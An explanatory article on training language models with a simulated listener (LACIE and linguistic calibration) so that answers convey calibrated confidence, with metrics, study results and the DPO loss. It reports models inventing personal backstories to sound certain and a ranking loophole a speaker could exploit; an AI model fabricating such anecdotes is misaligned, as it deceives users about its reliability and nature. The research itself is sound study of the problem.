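# Training language models on a listener's response to give calibrated, non-misleading answers

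## Why train a model on how its answers are received?

Listener-aware fine-tuning adjusts a language model after its initial training so that readers trust its answers to the right degree. Researchers developed this approach because language models tend to give wrong answers about as confidently as right ones. Readers use the wording around a claim to judge whether it is likely to be true. Listener-aware methods therefore include a reader in the training, usually a second language model, and adjust the first model according to what that reader comes to believe or decides to do.

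Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Burkina Faso. The model could answer "Ouagadougou," "I think it might be Ouagadougou, but I'm not sure," or "Ouagadougou. I lived there for two years and still miss the night market." All three answers make the same true claim, but a reader who knows little about West Africa might put the chance that it is true at 70% after the bare answer, 45% after the hedged one and 90% after the anecdote (the figures are illustrative). The anecdote is invented, since a language model has not lived anywhere, and it would raise the reader's confidence just as much if the model had wrongly named the country's second-largest city.

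Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, sort confidence cues into two kinds. Explicit markers state certainty or doubt, as in "I'm very sure" or "I am 100% confident". Implicit markers convey confidence through an authoritative tone, supporting detail or a personal backstory. Real models produce both. Asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered December and said it was confident because it remembered reading about the attack in school. Asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film was boosted by a Coolio song, the same model named the wrong film without expressing any doubt.

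### Terms and measures

The *speaker* is the language model being trained, which writes the answer. The *listener* is the person, or the model simulating a person, who receives it. *Induced confidence* is the probability the listener gives to a claim after reading the speaker's answer. The listener may also have to accept or reject the answer. Accepting a wrong answer is a *false acceptance*, and rejecting a right one is a *false rejection*.

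Belief and acceptance usually go together, but a reader in a hurry may accept an answer that he or she only half believes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour and trust as a state of mind, and they note that a wish to save time or effort also affects what people do.

A listener is *calibrated* when its confidence agrees with how often the claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims it rates at 0.7 turn out right. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

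$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ is the number in group $m$, $\mathrm{conf}$ is the group's average confidence, and $\mathrm{acc}$ is its share of right answers. A perfect ECE is zero. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so you can't tell from the ECE alone whether a listener trusts too much or too little.

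*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The two measures can give very different results. The table shows made-up confidence levels for three listeners who read the same ten answers, six right and four wrong.

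| Answer | Truth | Listener A | Listener B | Listener C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
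| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Listener A gives every answer 0.6, and six in ten are right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same constant 0.6 to argue that calibration alone is a poor target. A speaker that hedged every answer in the same words could produce this listener. Listener B is equally well calibrated and more useful. If each listener accepts the answers it rates above 0.5, Listener B accepts one wrong answer and rejects two right ones, whereas Listener A accepts all four wrong answers. Listener C ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it gives the wrong ones 0.85 and so also accepts all four. Its average confidence is 0.91, although only six in ten answers are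 right. A speaker therefore has to convey both the right overall level of confidence and the right difference in confidence between its good answers and its bad ones.

### Why calibrated internal probabilities are not enough

One could leave the listener out and work on the model's own probabilities. A language model computes a probability for each piece of text it might produce next, and researchers can use these numbers to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. These estimates can be too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests models on questions with four options, only one of which can be right, so confidence across the four should add up to 100%. It added up to roughly 135–243% when the user supplied the answer and 198–315% when the answer came from the model. Even a perfect estimate would not solve the problem, because the reader sees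 only the words of the answer.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about a model's confidence is lost when people read its answers. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and GPT-4o mini on short trivia questions. For multiple choice, they took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They showed 122 people in the United States 40 questions each, with the model's default explanation but no numerical confidence, and asked how likely the answer was to be right.

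| Model | Model's own confidence (ECE / AUROC) | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

People who read the models' default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. People also trusted the models far too much on the multiple-choice questions. Some of that excess trust probably comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They spread them evenly across levels of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample. Participants who expected the model's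 ordinary performance would have overrated it for that reason alone. The AUROC figures, which measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, are less open to this objection because they depend on how people ranked the answers. They would not change if everyone had been uniformly less trusting.

Results with a simulated listener are similar. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a Mistral-7B model judge trivia answers with the answer itself blanked out, so it had to rely on the phrasing. For speakers without further training, the listener's AUROC was 0.54 with Mistral-7B, 0.57 with Llama3-8B and 0.53 with Llama3-70B. The listener did no better with the largest speaker than with the smaller ones.

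The right-hand column of the table comes from a second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, with 179 other participants. The researchers prompted the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. People's confidence closely followed how sure the model sounded. Long explanations also raised confidence, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The researchers then simulated an honest speaker by keeping only the ratings for which the wording had matched the model's internal confidence, and both measures improved for all three models.

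That improvement should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "unsure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to score well on the same ratings they were evaluating. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the GPT-3.5 figures are 0.203 for ECE and 0.649 for AUROC, still clearly better than with default explanations. Matched wording also did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they could see that an answer was doubtful but had no better answer to replace it with.

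In that experiment the researchers picked the wording. When models choose their own, even recent ones do it badly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They made the test as lenient as possible by checking only whether a model uses a phrase such as "perhaps" consistently by its own standards, even if people use it differently. To estimate a model's internal confidence, they sampled further answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the original. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase and checked whether the average predicted the model's confidence when it used the phrase again. For GPT-5 the typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.11 within one dataset and 0.26 when the phrase appeared in a different dataset. Gemini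 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all had similar average confidence, so they did little to distinguish more confident answers from less confident ones.

Better wording can help only as far as a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues find that the AUROC of models' internal confidence, which measures this ability, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 in published work on factual questions. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. They conclude that models should still give doubtful answers but word them as uncertain. This works only if readers interpret the wording as intended.

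### The same words, different readers

How readers interpret a model's wording depends partly on the language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) first gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 MMLU questions in each of five languages and prompted them to attach a phrase of certainty or doubt to every answer. Human raters, and classifiers trained on their ratings, graded the phrases as weak, moderate or strong. Among GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 15–18% in the other languages. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 41% of English questions wrong overall and 38% of those it answered in strong terms, so readers could infer almost nothing from its strong wording about whether an answer was right.

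Researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese to act as listeners. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, each with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "It is most likely". Participants chose whether to use the model's answer or look it up later. The researchers define overreliance risk as the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on, multiplied by the share of such replies that were wrong.

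| Language | Reliance on strong wording | GPT-4o: strongly worded answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 25.2% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 34.2% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 55.0% |

The risk figures are estimates. They multiply reliance rates from geography trivia by error rates from MMLU exam questions, which assumes that people would behave alike on both. The Japanese result is still informative. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Hedges carry less warning in a language where they are routine, and training a model to add them without regard to the listener would not account for this.

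Unless prompted, models seldom express certainty or doubt, so most of their answers are plain, like "Ouagadougou". Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones, so a plain answer is far from neutral.

### Putting the listener into the training

Many chat models have already been trained on human reactions. Usually, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that this is one reason models give misleading answers, because people like long, detailed explanations whether or not the answer is right. Listener-aware training also uses a reaction, but checks it against the truth. It rewards the speaker when the listener believes a right answer or doubts a wrong one.

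There are two common ways to train the speaker with such a check. In *preference optimisation*, the speaker writes several answers to a question, a rule marks the better answer in each pair, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used version, trains directly on a stored set of pairs. *Reinforcement learning* gives each answer a number, the reward, and makes the speaker more likely to give answers whose reward is higher than expected. It normally scores new answers as the speaker changes.

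A wrong answer might be worded in three ways that give the listener confidence of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 in it. Preference pairs record that 0.2 is better than 0.7 and that 0.7 is better than 0.9, but not by how much. A reward equal to minus the square of the listener's confidence gives −0.81, −0.49 and −0.04, so the speaker also learns that going from 0.7 to 0.2 is a bigger improvement than going from 0.9 to 0.7. Training on such a reward usually takes more resources and is harder to keep stable than training on preference pairs.

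The listener can supply a decision or a probability. A decision to accept or reject is easy to collect and close to what people do with an answer, but with a cut-off of 0.5, the decision is the same whether the answer induces confidence of 0.55 or 0.99. A probability preserves that difference, though few readers would state one unprompted. LACIE builds preference pairs from decisions, while linguistic calibration uses reinforcement learning to reward the speaker for the probabilities its text induces.

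## How does training on accept-or-reject judgments work?

LACIE, short for Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence, builds training data from trivia questions. A fixed rule uses the listener's decision to accept or reject each response, together with the known answer, to determine which responses the speaker should have preferred. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained three open models this way. They used Mistral-7B, released in September 2023, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, released in April 2024. As of late 2026, all three are far behind the leading systems.

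### From trivia questions to labelled responses

The researchers drew 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large collection of general-knowledge questions that lists several acceptable phrasings of each answer. They used the base version of Mistral-7B, which has no extra training in following instructions or holding a conversation, to generate ten responses to each question. The responses differed because the model chose its words partly at random. The prompt asked for one or two sentences that showed how confident the model was and gave a reason for its answer. Asking for a reason probably led to some of the invented backstories.

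A second prompt extracted a short answer, usually one to three words, from each response. A response counted as right if this short answer exactly matched one of TriviaQA's accepted phrasings. Nothing else in the response affected the mark, so a response could name the right person, include false details and still count as right.

The listener was also the base version of Mistral-7B. The researchers prompted it to pretend to know nothing about the world, to accept answers that sounded confident and to reject the rest. The prompt included two examples, both about who wrote *Paradise Lost*. The correct reaction was "yes" to a response that claimed to be 100% sure and "no" to one that admitted to guessing at random. For every response, the researchers recorded the listener's probability of accepting it.

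Telling the listener to ignore its knowledge did not work well. When the same model played both parts, the listener accepted most of the responses, apparently because it favoured answers it would have given itself. The researchers therefore used a text search to replace every exact occurrence of the answer with a placeholder, leaving the rest of the response in place. If the speaker answered that Australia's first prime minister was Edmund Barton and added that he took office in 1901, the listener would see the date but not the name, and a model with some knowledge of Australian history could still recognise that the date fits the first prime minister. The published prompt also has a separate line for the final answer, which presumably held the placeholder too, since the listener is told in the prompt that the answer will be hidden.

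The researchers counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above 0.66. They chose this threshold because it was the median across the training data, so about half of the responses counted as accepted. "Accepted" therefore means that a response sounded more confident than the typical Mistral-7B response. A response with a probability of 0.6 counts as rejected, even though the listener was more likely to accept it than not.

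### Ranking the four outcomes

Every response now has two labels, right or wrong and accepted or rejected. LACIE ranks the four combinations as follows, with $U$ standing for how good an outcome is:

$$U(\text{right, accepted})=U(\text{wrong, rejected})>U(\text{right, rejected})>U(\text{wrong, accepted})$$

The table applies this ranking to four responses to the question about Australia's first prime minister, which the LACIE paper also uses as its example. The probabilities are invented.

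| Response | Truth | Listener's probability | Decision | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "I'm very sure it was Edmund Barton." | right | 0.90 | accept | best |
| B. "Alfred Deakin. I know because I read his biography." | wrong | 0.80 | accept | worst |
| C. "Edmund Barton? I'd give that a 25% chance." | right | 0.30 | reject | middle |
| D. "Maybe Alfred Deakin, but I'm guessing." | wrong | 0.20 | reject | best |

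Responses B and D form a preference pair. The listener accepts B and rejects D, and because both name the wrong man, D is preferred. Training on this pair makes the speaker more likely to hedge when it answers "Deakin" and less likely to invent a biography.

The same four responses give four more pairs: A over B, A over C, C over B and D over C. A and D tie, so they form no pair. Together with the earlier pair, these represent the five kinds of pair in LACIE's training data. The rarest kind occurred 2,757 times, and the researchers cut the others to match, leaving 13,785 pairs in total.

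The pair D over C is meant to discourage doubt about right answers, but the two responses differ in their answers as well as their wording, and the preferred one names the wrong man. The speaker therefore learns to prefer a wrong answer to a right one in a fifth of the data. Two other kinds of pair, A over B and C over B, favour the right answer and outnumber D over C two to one.

The tie between A and D raises a similar problem, because it ranks a right answer that convinces the listener no higher than a wrong answer that doesn't. A speaker able to give the right answer, Barton, could score just as well by naming Deakin doubtfully, though only the right answer would help someone who wanted to know it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users might rank the outcomes differently, and that a rule that ranks false rejections above false acceptances may not suit products where usability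 matters more than safety.

The trained speakers don't seem to have exploited this loophole. On the questions they still answered, the trained base versions of Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B were right 60%, 61% and 69% of the time. The untrained versions scored 62%, 56% and 64% on the same questions.

A short calculation shows how the ranking encourages caution. Give the two best outcomes a value of 1, the worst a value of 0, and a right but rejected answer a value $b$ somewhere in between. If a speaker has a probability $p$ of being right, sounding sure is worth $p$ on average. Hedging is worth $pb+(1-p)$. Sounding sure is the better choice only when

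$$p>\frac{1}{2-b}$$

Because $b$ is above zero, this cut-off is always above 50%. In a later trial with people, the researchers awarded points that correspond to $b=0.25$, which puts the cut-off at 57%. Preference training uses only the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't fix an exact value of $b$. But under any permitted value, a speaker with a 50% chance of being right should hedge.

### The training loss

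LACIE trains the speaker on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. *DiaWhisper-DPO* (2026), which applies the same method to transcribing clinical interviews, gives the standard loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}]\bigr)$$

$$\Delta_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x),\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)$$

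Here $x$ is the question with its prompt, $y_c$ is the better response and $y_r$ is the worse one. $\pi_\theta$ is the speaker during training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the speaker from the start of training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the gap between the two responses. Papers on DPO usually call $y_r$ the "rejected" response, but the listener may have accepted it, as in the pair D over B.

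Suppose the untrained speaker gives D a log-probability of −24 and B one of −20. It is about 55 times as likely to write the anecdote as the hedged guess, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −4. At the start of training, the speaker and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Later, the speaker might give D −21 and B −23, which makes the hedged guess about seven times as likely as the anecdote. The bracket is now $2-(-4)=6$. With $\beta=0.1$, the value in *DiaWhisper-DPO*, the loss falls to 0.44. The pair also has less effect on further training, because the slope of the loss is proportional to $1-\sigma$, which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.35. The pairs on which the speaker has improved least therefore affect training most.

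The loss depends only on how likely the speaker is to write the better response relative to the worse one. Training can therefore make both less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. The speaker then becomes more likely to write something else. This may be one reason LACIE's speakers often declined to answer after training, although the training data contained no examples of this.

The researchers used QLoRA, which saves memory by keeping a compressed copy of the original model fixed and training a small set of added weights. Training ran for at most 250 steps. At regular intervals, the speaker answered held-out questions, and the researchers used the listener's judgments of those answers to choose which version of the speaker to keep. The 7-billion-parameter models needed two graphics processors, and the 70-billion-parameter model needed four. After training, the speaker works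 without the listener.

All three speakers were trained on responses that Mistral-7B wrote. A pair such as D over B therefore reflects Mistral-7B's mistakes, on questions that the much larger Llama3-70B may well have been able to answer correctly. Llama3-70B could still learn from these pairs which phrasings the listener accepts and that wrong answers should be expressed with doubt, but the pairs didn't show which of its own answers were likely to be wrong.

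### Results with the simulated listener

The researchers tested each speaker by having it answer 1,000 other TriviaQA questions once and passing the answers to the same Mistral-7B listener. They report AUROC, ECE, *precision* (the share of accepted answers that are right) and *recall* (the share of right answers that the listener accepts).

The researchers mainly compared LACIE-trained models with the same models without LACIE training, and with models trained by DPO to prefer right answers to wrong ones, regardless of the listener. The second comparison is more informative because LACIE's pairs also carry information about which answers are right, and that alone might change how a speaker expresses itself. The researchers ran both comparisons for the base models and for the chat versions, which had already learned to follow instructions.

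| Speaker | Training | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | none | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| | correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B chat | none | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| | correctness only | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| | LACIE | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Llama3-8B base | none | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
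| | correctness only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Llama3-8B chat | none | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| | correctness only | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Llama3-70B base | none | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| | correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Llama3-70B chat | none | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
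| | correctness only | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| | LACIE | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Across the three base models, LACIE raised AUROC by an average of 20.7 points on a 100-point scale, lowered ECE by 7.8 points and raised precision by 18 points. Llama3-70B had the largest AUROC gain, from near chance to 80, even though it had learned from another model's answers. LACIE's AUROC was also an average of 13.3 points higher than that of correctness-only training, so most of the improvement seems to depend on the listener.

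The chat models improved less, by 12.7 points of AUROC over their untrained versions. Their advantage over correctness-only training averaged 11.7 points, with 22 points for Mistral-7B, 12 for Llama3-70B and only 1 for Llama3-8B. For Llama3-8B chat, correctness-only training matched LACIE's precision and had a very slightly better ECE, though the differences in AUROC and ECE are no larger than the reported standard errors.

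LACIE mainly improved Llama3-8B chat's recall. The listener accepted 83% of its right answers, compared with 56% after correctness-only training. The two versions have almost the same AUROC, so they separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but the LACIE version phrases more of its right answers confidently enough to clear the listener's fixed threshold of 0.66. This matters to a reader who accepts and rejects answers as the listener does, though a reader with a lower threshold might see little difference between the two versions.

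The researchers also published the answer counts behind these scores for the base version of Mistral-7B. The listener accepted 370 right answers and 250 wrong ones from the untrained speaker. After LACIE training, it accepted 252 right answers and 109 wrong ones, a 56% fall in false acceptances. False rejections rose from 115 to 173, an increase of 50%, although the paper gives it as 34%. After correctness-only training, the listener accepted 258 right answers and 139 wrong ones, and rejected 286 right ones. LACIE training led to almost as many accepted right answers as correctness-only training, with fewer errors of both kinds. Its count of false rejections is low partly because the speaker abstained on some questions, and the listener can't reject a right answer that the speaker never gave.

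A good prompt can provide some of the same benefits without any training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested a prompt, devised by Tian and colleagues in 2023, that asks a model to state a numerical confidence with its answer, and passed the output to their listener. With Llama3-70B, this gave an AUROC of 0.69, an ECE of 0.12, precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.98. The LACIE-trained chat version had a slightly higher AUROC, at 0.70, but was worse on the other three measures. The researchers caution that the prompt mostly produces confidence near 0% or 100%, which can make ECE look artificially good when a model is usually right. The LACIE-trained base version of Llama3-70B beat the prompt on AUROC and precision, but the listener accepted only 40% of its right answers. The case for training is stronger for Mistral-7B, where ECE was 0.30 with the prompt, compared with 0.12 for the LACIE-trained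 base model and 0.09 for the LACIE-trained chat model.

### Limits of the measures

The usual ECE formula weights each group by its number of answers, but LACIE's version counts all groups equally. Suppose 950 answers fall into a group where confidence and accuracy differ by 0.02, and 50 fall into a group where they differ by 0.40. The usual ECE is 0.04, and the unweighted one is 0.21. If the larger gap belonged to the 950 answers instead, the usual ECE would be 0.38, but the unweighted one would still be 0.21. LACIE's ECE could therefore change because of a few unusual answers, or stay the same despite a change that affects most answers.

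LACIE's ECE also leaves out questions the speaker didn't answer, because "I don't know" makes no claim that could be true or false. But the trained base models abstained on a quarter to a third of the questions, mostly ones that the untrained models tended to get wrong. The ECE scores before and after training therefore cover different sets of questions, and the later set is easier.

The paper mentions excluding abstentions when it describes ECE, but not AUROC. If its AUROC counts an abstention as a wrong answer that the listener doubts, then every "I don't know" would improve the score, even when the speaker could have answered correctly. This would favour LACIE over correctness-only training for the three base models and Mistral-7B chat, where LACIE produced more abstentions, but not for the two Llama 3 chat models, where it produced slightly fewer. Abstention is unlikely to explain the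 whole gain, because AUROC rose by 13 points for Llama3-8B chat, which abstained on only 8% of questions after training.

A bigger concern is that the same listener, Mistral-7B, judged the training responses, helped choose which version of each speaker to keep, and graded the final answers. A speaker could score well by learning phrases that this model accepts, whether or not they would affect other listeners the same way. Some of LACIE's advantage over correctness-only training may come from learning such phrases, because the correctness-only pairs didn't reflect the listener's judgments. This can't account for all of the advantage, since people in a small trial accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from a LACIE-trained Mistral-7B than from the untrained one.

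### How the wording changed

Before training, the listener gave Mistral-7B's right and wrong answers about the same average probability. After LACIE training, the average for wrong answers was much lower than for right ones. To find out what had changed in the text, the researchers coded 100 examples by hand without knowing which model had written each one. They noted supporting details, backstories and other implicit cues, explicit statements of confidence or doubt, hedges, abstentions, irrelevant answers and answers with no such features.

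The trained speaker gave slightly more detail than the untrained one when it was right and less when it was wrong. It hedged more on wrong answers and declined to answer some of the questions it would have got wrong, whereas the untrained speaker rarely hedged and never abstained in this sample. Explicit confidence markers also became more common, but the coding counts both "I'm 20% confident" and "I'm 100% confident" as explicit markers, so the increase doesn't mean that the speaker became more confident. Bare answers became less common, so readers had more information for judging what the speaker said.

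Before training, Mistral-7B sounded equally sure of a wrong answer about a Michelle Pfeiffer film with a Coolio song and a right answer about Pearl Harbor. After training, the speaker guessed that the film was a Batman film, but its answer included the caveats that it was not too sure and didn't know what the film was about. The guess is wrong (the film is *Dangerous Minds*), but few readers would rely on it. For the Pearl Harbor question, the trained speaker answered December, gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason and stated 100% confidence.

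The second reply is well calibrated but rather rude. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained speaker, when confident, often stressed how easy the question was, and warn that users may find this annoying. The training data did not penalize rudeness, and if a scornful tone makes an answer sound certain, the ranking rewards that tone whenever the answer is right.

The trained model also still gives false backstories. The ranking discourages them in wrong answers, where they make the listener more likely to accept, but in a right answer, a made-up memory of a school lesson can help the answer get the best rank. The researchers acknowledge that LACIE does nothing to make such statements true, and suggest that the same method of building pairs could be used to penalise false ones.

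### Replications and later work

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no independent replication of LACIE and no direct successor that uses its accept-or-reject training to calibrate newer models' answers. The closest later work uses similar training for other purposes. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) uses 3,554 preference examples built from TriviaQA to train models to accept good arguments and resist bad ones. The model learns to react to what others tell it, so its role is closer to the listener's than the speaker's.

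*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A speaker model solves a problem, and the researchers cut off its reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three listener models continue from each point and give their own answers. The speaker earns a reward each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The aim is reasoning that leads to the speaker's conclusion, so the listeners test whether the argument can be followed and don't judge how confident it sounds.

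The listener reward improved faithfulness but reduced accuracy. For Qwen3-14B, one of the two speakers, the researchers planted a hint in the question and measured how often the model's output mentioned using the hint when it changed the answer. Averaged over four benchmarks, this rate rose by 4.1 points, but accuracy fell by 3.2. When the researchers added a bonus for right answers to the same reward, the model did worse on average than the untrained one on both measures. Both measures improved when they trained for the two goals separately, first with the listener reward and then with ordinary supervised training on the final answers alone. The rate of mentioning the hint rose by 2.5 points and accuracy by 1.8.

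LACIE also combines correctness and the listener's reaction in a single signal, and the two goals conflict in one case, the D over C pairs. The conflict that Sivakumaran and colleagues found may not carry over, because they used reinforcement learning on reasoning problems while LACIE uses stored pairs of short trivia answers. Their result still suggests training the speaker on the right answers first and then only on pairs in which both responses give the same answer in different words, an experiment that would be easy to run on LACIE's data.

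## How can a model be rewarded for the confidence it induces?

LACIE reduces the listener's reaction to a yes or a no, so the speaker doesn't learn to distinguish mild trust from near certainty. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, keep the listener's probabilities and reward the speaker according to how much probability the listener assigns to the true answer. Their speaker also writes paragraphs containing many claims, whereas LACIE's speaker answers a trivia question in a sentence or two.

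### Calibration relative to a reader

Suppose a doctor asks a language model to write up a patient's case. The request is the query, $q$, and the model's text is the long answer, $z$. Later the doctor has to answer a question, $x$, such as which condition the patient has. The true answer is $y$. After reading the text, the doctor assigns a probability to each possible answer, perhaps 20% to Condition A and 80% to Condition B. These probabilities are the forecast, $f(x,z)$, and $f(x,z)_y$ is the probability assigned to the true answer. The function $f$ represents the listener, whom Band and colleagues call the reader.

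They define a speaker as *linguistically calibrated* with respect to a reader if its text leads that reader to calibrated forecasts. The weakest version of the definition looks only at the reader's favourite answer:

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{favourite answer is right}\mid \text{reader gives it probability } p\bigr)=p\quad\text{for every } p$$

This is *confidence calibration*, which is what "calibration" has meant so far. *Classwise calibration* extends the condition to every answer the reader considers, so a diagnosis given a 20% chance should be right 20% of the time. *Distribution calibration* is stricter still. Among all cases where the complete forecast was 20% for A and 80% for B, A must be right in 20% and B in 80%.

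The same text can therefore be calibrated for one reader and not for another. If a model writes "probably" before claims that are right 75% of the time, it is calibrated for a reader who takes "probably" to mean 75%, but a reader who takes it to mean 90% will be overconfident. The definition doesn't refer to the speaker's internal probabilities. It also avoids having to decide how confident a paragraph is as a whole, because only the reader's answers to particular questions count.

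Researchers could instead reward the speaker directly for the good decisions its readers make. But they would then have to track what readers decided after reading the text and how those decisions turned out, whereas they can collect a forecast as soon as someone has read it.

### Why the log reward favours the true probability

The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the true answer:

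$$R=\log f(x,z)_y$$

It is zero when the reader is certain of the true answer, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is highest when the forecast equals the true probability. To see why, take a question with only two possible answers, A and B, where A is right with probability $p$. If the text induces confidence $c$ in A, the average reward and its slope are

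$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p\log c+(1-p)\log(1-c),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{dc}=\frac{p}{c}-\frac{1-p}{1-c}$$

The slope is positive when $c<p$, zero when $c=p$ and negative when $c>p$, so the average reward peaks at $c=p$.

The table shows this calculation for a claim that is right 70% of the time. The last column applies LACIE's threshold of 0.66, with a value of 1 for the two best outcomes, 0 for a false acceptance and 0.25 for a false rejection.

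| Induced confidence | Log reward if right | Log reward if wrong | Average log reward | Average value with a 0.66 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.475 |
| 0.65 | −0.431 | −1.050 | −0.616 | 0.475 |
| 0.70 | −0.357 | −1.204 | **−0.611** | 0.700 |
| 0.95 | −0.051 | −2.996 | −0.935 | 0.700 |
| 0.99 | −0.010 | −4.605 | −1.389 | 0.700 |

The log reward is highest at 0.70 and lower at 0.95 than at 0.50. The threshold reward is the same at 0.70, 0.95 and 0.99, since the listener accepts the claim in each case. In LACIE's training data, two wordings of the same answer that induced 0.70 and 0.95 would get the same label and so never form a pair. The threshold also exaggerates the difference between 0.65 and 0.70, where the log reward barely changes.

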